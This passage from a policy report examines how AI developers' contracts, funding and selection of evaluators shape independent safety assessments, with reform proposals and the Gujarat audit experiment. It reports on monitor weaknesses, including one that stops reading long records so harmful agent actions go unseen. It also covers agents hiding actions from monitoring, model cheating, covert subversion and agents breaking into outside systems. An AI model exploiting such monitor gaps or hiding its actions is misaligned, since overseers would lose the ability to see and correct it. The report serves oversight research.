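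Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on when the evaluator proposes to publish. An evaluator who tests a model before launch may therefore have to wait until launch to publish, when it is too late for the public to object. The definition also covers individual versions of a model, so results from a version without safeguards could stay confidential after OpenAI released the ordinary version. If OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to release, the findings behind that decision would stay confidential unless OpenAI chose to share them.

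Another, more generous excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial results from publicly available models without approval. It also permits disclosures that a law or court requires, though the evaluator must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts makes an exception for voluntarily warning a regulator about a danger, though the full contracts may, since OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative.

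OpenAI has approved critical work. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after its review, and it later approved METR's post about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. But its communications team took part in that review. Such a team also protects a company's reputation, so secrecy and accuracy don't fully explain its involvement.

### How a review can remove the evidence

Suppose an evaluator plants 200 harmful actions in the records of agents running on an unreleased model, to test whether OpenAI's monitoring system detects them. The monitor misses 62, and the evaluator finds that it stops processing very long records partway through. The evaluator's draft report calls the monitor inadequate because it missed 31% of the harmful actions, all of them late in long records.

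OpenAI would have a good reason to remove the explanation. Anyone who knew about the reading limit could use it to hide an attack, so keeping it secret until OpenAI had fixed the fault would protect the public as well as the company.

The 31% figure would help an attacker much less, but it came from an unreleased model's outputs, so OpenAI could remove it too under the 2025 definition.

The review for accuracy might then change the rest. OpenAI could say that it had since updated the monitor and ask the evaluator to write "an earlier version". It could also object to the word "inadequate", arguing that a separate safeguard would have stopped most of the missed actions. If the evaluator had tested that safeguard, this would be a question of fact. If it hadn't, OpenAI would be asking it to accept an untested claim. A developer with the right to approve the text can insist on such a change without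 showing that its claim is true.

After redaction, the published sentence might say that an earlier version of the monitor missed some harmful actions in long records. That would be true and reveal no secret, but readers couldn't tell whether the monitor missed 1% or 31%. If agents attempted 50 harmful actions in a year, a monitor that missed 1% would probably overlook one at most, while a monitor that missed 31% would overlook about 15. A lighter redaction would keep the figures and remove the explanation of the fault, with a note that OpenAI had asked for the removal.

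In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

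Despite these terms, the summary revealed that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitor, which was a serious problem for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outsiders have too little detail to judge whether the fixes are likely to work.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

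By the time that summary appeared in October, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators more freedom. In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

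These phrases leave a lot of room for disagreement. "Without editorial control" clearly rules out rewriting a conclusion, but a developer might think it still allows deleting the figure that supports it. OpenAI openly made a similar reservation, saying that assessors should control their findings but developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

"Employee-like" is also vague, because a large company doesn't let every employee read everything. METR proposed a more precise standard in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's ideal was for evaluators to be able to use the same code and infrastructure as the developer's own researchers on a subject. That would cover the software for training models and for running simulations. Under this standard, an evaluator studying deception could demand whatever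 OpenAI's own deception researchers use, but not the company's sales records.

The one-page White House accord, signed later in September, commits the companies to much less. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews. A developer could satisfy it with a brief assessment of a narrow question and then edit the report, which would break Amodei's promise.

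### The negotiations in October

As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Both companies worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This could prevent theft, but it would also show the developer what the evaluators were investigating and might discourage other employees from talking to them.

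By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish.

With new evaluators, though, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on their reports and approve them while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A practical argument for this is that newcomers are more likely to misread an internal record or accidentally reveal a secret. But Amodei's promise, as Reuters quotes it, made no exception for newcomers. A new evaluator might also hold back criticism to earn the freedom to publish later. Accenture might fall under these terms, though Anthropic hasn't said so publicly.

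OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This appears to conflict with its earlier practice. OpenAI said in its 2025 post that it reviews and approves evaluators' publications, and the terms of the summer monitoring exercise barred METR and Redwood from independently disclosing redactions. OpenAI may have changed its policy between the summer and October, in which case its reply describes only the new terms.

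Written guarantees of editorial freedom would not remove every pressure on evaluators. METR and Redwood said in their Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and this worry affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting it. An evaluator with complete control over its text could make the same compromises.

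The researchers' open letter, which had more than 200 signatories by then, tries to address both problems. Besides its conditions on money, it calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the company Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

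### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols, including rules on disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication, but the four assignments are quite different. The table is based on descriptions by OpenAI and the evaluators. Checkpoints are versions of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

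| Evaluator | Subject | Material available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist control | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
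| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo and Transluce have given the length of their assignments. Apollo's four months with six staff come to roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce will have six weeks, beginning in early December. A planned follow-on assessment would take about eight weeks in early 2027 and give Transluce broader access, as well as information about how test results affect model release decisions.

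OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of a possible second assignment, a broad assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply devices and office space. METR also refuses payment for such work, while Apollo generally charges market rates.

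Goodfire, which sells its technology to AI developers, has the most complicated position. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that the proposed price was more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

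Goodfire will use its software to monitor training, find the causes of bad behaviour and help OpenAI correct them. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a model and hopes to sell more software is poorly placed to tell the public whether the model is safe enough.

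### How the agreed scope limits the conclusions

METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run, the largest. Outsiders would probably have chosen that run too, since it is likely to produce some of OpenAI's most capable models. But they can't learn from one run how often serious misconduct happens across the company.

Who selects the runs affects whether an evaluator finds misconduct. Suppose 3 of a developer's 20 training runs contain serious misconduct. An evaluator that picks one run at random has a 15% chance of getting a bad one, and an evaluator that picks five has about a 60% chance of getting at least one. But a developer that knows which runs are bad could offer any of the other 17, and the evaluator would find no serious misconduct however well it worked. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the run for METR in this way.

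OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

Apollo's agreement has a similar limit. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods. If those periods covered two months of a year, Apollo could report finding no attempts in those months, but OpenAI could not fairly cite the result as evidence about the other ten.

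OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable document may well contain trade secrets too, and Apollo can't judge a document it hasn't seen.

Transluce has a better way to show readers the effect of such refusals. It can ask OpenAI for more access as it works, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused most requests about one kind of test, readers would know to be suspicious about that area, even without seeing the tests.

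Each embedded Transluce staff member also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A background check is reasonable for someone who will handle unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use its approval power to keep out a researcher who had criticised it, so it would help if Transluce also reported any rejections.

### What the evaluators can publish

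Apollo plans one report on the incentives created by training and another on tests, internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Both will describe Apollo's methods and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

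Similar terms give Transluce editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions, and Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

These terms are clearly better on disclosure than the ones OpenAI published in 2025, which made the contract itself confidential. In the example of the monitor that missed 31% of harmful actions, OpenAI might still remove the figure, but the evaluator could now tell readers that OpenAI had removed important evidence. Readers couldn't work out how many harmful actions the monitor would miss, but they would know that the published sentence wasn't the whole finding.

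A larger gap is that Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive answers from released models but only 50% from the internal one. The public report could include the 90% but not the 50%, even though the internal model might be more capable and already in use at the company. Transluce's announcement doesn't say whether it could publish the results if OpenAI later released the model.

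Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redaction to the committee. Someone with authority over OpenAI's managers will therefore see the findings withheld from the public. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so the public has to trust it to act on them.

### Apollo's rule on staff conversations

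Apollo has also agreed not to publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week to speed up training. If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can look for a week-long gap in the monitoring records and report any gap it finds. But if those records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

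The rule has a sensible purpose. The engineer might have misremembered, or confused a test system with the real one, so Apollo would be wrong to present her remark as a fact about OpenAI. Careful investigators usually look for a second source anyway.

OpenAI controls both ways of confirming the remark, since it decides whether to give the attestation and which records Apollo can search. OpenAI would also learn from a request for attestation that someone had talked. If only three of the employees Apollo can interview knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably guess who it was. That risk would worry a cautious employee after the October dismissals of three safety researchers.

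OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee would therefore have no obvious way to report a problem in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

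### Whether this is employee-level access

Transluce answers this question for its own pilot. It writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

All three dismissed researchers think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's public promise of employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, they say the structure of the agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. Mikita Balesni wrote that during his last week at the company he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. Since Altman had already made the promise, Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer.

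The three have their own dispute with OpenAI, which may affect their judgement, but others have made the same criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. People often argue about a risk on Slack before anyone writes a formal document. If a safety report says that a team accepted a known weakness, the messages might show that a manager overruled two engineers who had objected.

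Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could have excellent access to a model's training and still not learn whether managers had skipped a required test before the model's release. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. In the passage, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". The November agreements probably meet that commitment, but they don't provide what Altman promised.

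Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has set different terms for each evaluator. Some variation is inevitable because the evaluators do different jobs. But if each negotiates alone, OpenAI can refuse one a right it has given another. For example, Transluce's right to report every declined request would be useful to all of them.

The best argument for the agreements is that they give outsiders earlier and less limited access than they had before. METR will be able to study checkpoints from a very large training run, and Apollo will be able to examine whether training itself rewards subversion. No law required OpenAI to allow this. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

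OpenAI also argues that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet and expects to deepen these relationships over time. A company that has never had outsiders in its training systems can reasonably begin with a limited project, and the evaluators will learn from it which records to ask for next. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the four projects reasonable if they lead to better ones.

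So far, the evidence that small pilots will lead to better assessments consists mostly of stated intentions. The most specific plan is for Transluce's second assessment, and Transluce says its details are not final. The argument for starting small will look much stronger if that assessment lets Transluce follow test results through to a release decision. If OpenAI instead repeats six-week pilots on selected tests, the critics will have been right to call this a retreat.

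### Terms at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has given evaluators more access than OpenAI has. The access it gave METR's staff in October is close to the standard METR had proposed. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of AI research at the company show that an evaluator can see nearly as much as an employee and still be unable to publish the most important evidence.

According to Tom's Guide, METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic says that evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish. METR's report on the incidents should show how far that freedom extends to Anthropic's own failures. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access and reporting by embedded evaluators are not settled.

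Google signed the White House accord but doesn't appear to have published any terms for embedded evaluators. The closest equivalent is from METR's pilot study in early 2026, in which Google had the right to approve any disclosure of its non-public information.

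## Proposals to change who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Even with better publication terms, the developer still chooses its evaluator. When the developer also pays, it helps decide who supplies the money, who does the work and how large the fee is. Most reform proposals would give at least one of these decisions to someone else.

A developer's influence over an evaluation depends on which decisions it controls. If it funds the evaluation, it can stop paying. If it selects the evaluator, it can pick one that it expects to be lenient. If it sets the fee, it can limit how much work the evaluator does, for example by paying for two weeks of testing when an investigation would take two months.

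| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-pays model | The developer | The developer | The two, by negotiation |
| Pooled funding | Many developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | The fund |
| "Pay but not select" | The developer | An outside body | Still open |
| Random assignment | Any of these sources | A lottery | Usually whoever runs the lottery |
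| Compulsory rotation | Usually the developer | The developer, within a time limit | The two, by negotiation |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The developer, by invitation | Donors and the evaluator |
| Public money | Taxpayers | A government | A government |

As METR's unpaid work at OpenAI shows, philanthropy changes who supplies the money but not who chooses.

### A common fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They compare it to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

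Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide which evaluators qualified and which methods they could use. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

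Under this plan, a developer couldn't punish a critical evaluator by withholding its next fee, but it could try to influence the fund. The Forum is the developers' association, and whoever provides the first money will probably help write the first rules. A list of approved methods could exclude a test that developers dislike without anyone rejecting a particular evaluator.

Unless a law required contributions, developers could leave the fund. If one company supplied $50 million of a $120 million fund, the managers would have good reason to keep it happy so that it stayed. Basing contributions on capital spending could also cause disputes. A developer that rents most of its computing power may have little capital spending, so it would pay less than a rival that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous.

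### Paying without choosing

Miles Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, reported by MINT Research, that "auditees can pay but not select". The developer would pay for its evaluation, and an outside body, perhaps a regulator, would choose the evaluator. Brundage made the suggestion in a brief reply on X and left the details open.

A developer that paid the evaluator directly could still bargain down the fee, dispute the hours or pay late. The outside body would therefore need to set the fee and preferably collect it before the work began. It would also have to forbid other business between the developer and the evaluator, because a developer could reward a mild report with an unrelated contract. The industry might also influence the outside body, particularly if its staff hoped to work for developers later.

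A law can make evaluation compulsory and still let developers choose their evaluators. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, but the developers will commission the audits themselves. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which a government licenses private organisations that compete to certify developers. Licensing could exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still hire the most lenient licensed organisation.

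LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for any harm has reason to want an accurate assessment, even an unwelcome one. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes insurers as natural payers, but recommends no particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work.

The insurer's incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. If an insurer with $10 billion in capital covers a developer with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. The insurer would have little reason to spend $20 million checking for that danger, although the check could be well worth it for everyone else.

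### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both payment and selection comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator.

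The system required auditors to have technical qualifications, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. So at least some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

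Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new system with the regulator over two years. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
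- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but standard audits showed only 7% doing so.

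Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants in the new system, where the plant couldn't choose or pay its auditor and someone might check the auditor's work. The improvement therefore came at least partly from firms changing their behavior, not just from attracting more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The size of this effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

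An honest report was most likely to bring penalties for the dirtiest plants. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it warned the plant of closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. An honest report about an AI model might have less effect if nobody could impose a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures "as a single package", so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They expected the measures to depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone sometimes checked its work. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measurement, a randomly assigned auditor would still skimp on it.

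Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first year, before the accuracy bonus began, so the other three measures probably had some effect without it. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests the bonus helped too, but something else might have changed at the same time.

The experiment also didn't test a levy. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the plants in the new system paid nothing and had no contribution to withhold. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' separate report on the experiment, proposed charging plants to sustain the pool. The regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and issued the new version in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the study. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants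 pay a fixed fee. Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people who repeated the readings began to collude with auditors.

### What could replace the repeat reading

The system that worked in Gujarat included repeat readings as well as the lottery and the pool, so a reform of AI evaluation that left out the repeat readings would be a different system. Repeating an evaluation of an AI model is harder than taking a second sample from the same pipe because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, a model can give different answers to the same question, and an update can change its behaviour within a month.

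A second evaluator could repeat part of the work on a frozen copy of the model and compare success rates, but these vary by chance. If the model's true success rate at a dangerous task were 10% and two honest evaluators each made 200 attempts, their results could differ by six percentage points. A difference of 20 points would be suspicious, but a small one would not show whether either evaluator was honest.

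AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026 shows part of what such a check would require. The model ran inside a sealed computing environment in which Google couldn't see the test questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model this way, but with different questions, so neither test checked the other. Two evaluators could use the same method with the same questions.

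MINT Research reports that the sealed environment added less than 5% to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's services helped to verify that the environment was secure. A regulator relying on this method for repeat checks would want someone other than Google to verify that.

Another approach is to plant something the evaluator ought to find. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical version in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. For an AI evaluation, the body that assigned the evaluator could have a copy of the model trained to misbehave in a particular way, or insert records of misconduct into the logs. If the evaluator missed the planted fault, it might be careless or lack the necessary skill. If its working notes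 mentioned the fault but its report didn't, it might have withheld the finding deliberately, which would be much more serious. The developer would have to cooperate with such tests without warning the evaluator.

Neither method works well for judgements, such as whether a safeguard is adequate. A second evaluator could read the same evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's, but two honest experts may disagree. Paying a bonus for agreement, as Gujarat did for matching readings, would encourage evaluators to write whatever they expected the second evaluator to write. A repeat check also can't reveal that the scope was too narrow if both evaluators had to work within it.

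### Compulsory rotation

Rotation limits how long an evaluator may work for one developer. Koivula and Tlaie include it in their plan and note that listed companies in the United Kingdom already have to change auditors periodically. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation around 2002, but legislators didn't adopt it.

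An evaluator in its last year with a developer has no renewal to lose by writing a harsh report, but the report could still affect its chances with the next developer. If developers continue to choose their evaluators, an evaluator's best preparation for losing one client may be a reputation for being easy to work with.

Gujarat's old system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet 29% of audits still contained false reports of compliance. This rotation rule might have kept the problem from being worse, but it wasn't enough while plants chose and paid their auditors.

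Changing evaluators also wastes what the previous one learned about the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor must first learn a complicated business. If an evaluator needed six weeks to understand a developer's systems, that would take up about a third of a four-month assignment but only about 6% of a two-year one. A term of two or three years would therefore make sense, if neither the developer nor the evaluator could extend it.

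### Donations and public money

Philanthropy can fund evaluators while developers and legislators argue about a levy, but some donors also have ties to AI companies. AVERI's donors include AI company employees who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These employees may want tougher scrutiny than their employers do, even if they own shares in the companies.

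An evaluator with an endowment would worry less about its donors, since it wouldn't need them to renew their grants. But an evaluator that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $125 million to support a budget of $5 million. A cheaper option is for donors to give to a common fund that makes long-term grants and doesn't tell them in advance which evaluators it will support.

Governments can pay public employees to evaluate AI systems or hire others to do it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by outside groups with grants, and by AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest example of a government employing its own evaluators, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding at the start of 2026, according to *Frontier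 AI Auditing*.

The case for public involvement is that private demand may reward less rigorous evaluators. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* records that one respondent to a US government consultation thought market incentives probably favoured "lax audits" and wanted the government to strengthen auditors' independence.

But a public evaluator depends on politicians. The American institute, CAISI, evaluates models under voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway notes that the current administration reorganised it and that industry sources described it as "sidelined". A government that wants developers to build data centres in its country could pressure its evaluators even if no developer asked it to. A budget fixed for several years and a director whom ministers couldn't easily dismiss would help, though neither would give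 the evaluator access to an unreleased model.

### Where the money from a levy would go

A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. Revenue is a convenient basis because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but an ambitious developer with few customers would pay little.

Suppose an independent fund collects the money, spends $5 million on administration, and divides the other $45 million into $37.5 million for original evaluations and $7.5 million for repeat checks. If an evaluator's staff cost $400,000 each per year, including overheads, an evaluation by a team of six working for four months costs $800,000. The fund could pay for about 47 such original evaluations from this one developer's levy.

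The fund then picks an evaluator by lottery and promises it $800,000 for a complete report, whatever the report concludes. In the earlier formula, the evaluator's expected loss from an unwelcome report was (*p* − *q*) × *V*. An unwelcome report doesn't change the evaluator's chance of winning the next lottery, so *p* equals *q* for assignments from the fund, and the evaluator has no financial reason to soften its findings. The developer has already paid, so it can't save money by objecting.

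The fund's managers could still put pressure on evaluators, because they decide which ones enter the lottery. They could remove an evaluator for being "difficult" or for failing to use approved methods. If developers had seats on the fund's board, an evaluator would have to consider how several of them might react. This pressure would be harder to apply if managers had to give written reasons for every removal and evaluators could appeal to someone outside the fund.

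The developer's engineers could answer questions slowly, or its lawyers could contest every page of the draft. If the evaluator's share of the levy ran out after four months, a one-month delay would use up a quarter of the budget. The fund could reduce this pressure by charging the developer for extra time due to delays it caused. An evaluator's staff might also hope for jobs at the developer, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors.

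Legislators would be another source of pressure if the levy were compulsory. A developer that disliked the evaluations could lobby to cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.02%. This would reduce the fund's income from $50 million to $10 million and affect every evaluator, including those the developer did not object to.

Some evaluators might refuse to take part. METR, for example, accepts no compensation for assessing risks, so it would have to decide whether money from a compulsory levy counted as payment from developers. A sensible rule would let such evaluators enter the lottery and decline the fee.

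### Too few people to draw from

The main practical objection to a lottery is that there may be too few qualified evaluators to enter it. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that the organisations doing this work probably had only a few hundred full-time employees focused on frontier AI. In the levy example, 47 assignments would need about 94 full-time staff. Five developers of the same size would need about 470, which could exceed the existing workforce. A levy could therefore raise money faster than evaluators could hire qualified staff, so the fund would have to start smaller and pay for training.

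Evaluators also have different skills, so drawing one at random from a single list could send SecureBio's biologists to study whether a model resists control. The fund could hold a separate lottery for each subject, but some lotteries might have only two or three entrants. The fund could also draw a lead evaluator who would hire specialists, an arrangement that *Frontier AI Auditing* supports. The lead evaluator would then choose who did some of the most important work, so the fund would need to approve those choices.

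Developers could bias the lottery if they carried out the security checks on candidates. In the earlier example, five honest evaluators could examine a model, and two of them would judge its safeguards inadequate. A fair lottery gives a 40% chance of drawing one of those two. If the developer correctly guessed who they were and rejected one on security grounds, the chance would fall to 25%. If it rejected both, the chance would be zero, although the draw would still look random.

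Developers have a legitimate reason to worry about who sees their unreleased models. An independent body could vet every evaluator before the draw, when nobody would know which developer each one would examine. A developer could still raise a specific concern later, such as an evaluator's work for a close rival, but someone else would decide whether it was serious enough to disqualify the evaluator. National security rules may also bar foreign evaluators from some systems, which would reduce the pool further.

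A fund would probably also take longer to appoint an evaluator than a developer hiring one directly. It would have to hold the draw, check for conflicts of interest and arrange access, while evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Gujarat's researchers avoided some of this delay by assigning auditors at the start of each year. An AI fund could do the same, so that the evaluator had its contract and security clearance before the developer finished the model. For urgent investigations, such as one into an attack by a developer's agents, the fund could keep a few teams on call and draw from those.

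## Proposals to make access a legal right

Even if an independent fund chose an evaluator by lottery and paid it well, the developer could still refuse to show it an unreleased model unless a law required access. Legislators in Illinois, California and the European Union have passed laws on outside evaluation, and members of the US Congress have introduced a bill. The table compares who would choose the evaluator, who would pay it, what it could see and what the public could read.

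| Law | Status | Who selects | Who pays | Guaranteed access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Developer | Usually the developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; state criteria due by 2028 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer | None | No findings |
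| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration from 2029 | Developer | Usually the developer | None | Register of auditors |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer | Not specified | Free use of released models for some evaluators | Those evaluators' findings, after a limited delay |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable from August 2026 | European Commission | European Commission | The model, including source code | At the Commission's discretion |
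| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Developer, from a licensed list if it is very large | Developer, or not specified | Records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report |

### Illinois's compulsory audit

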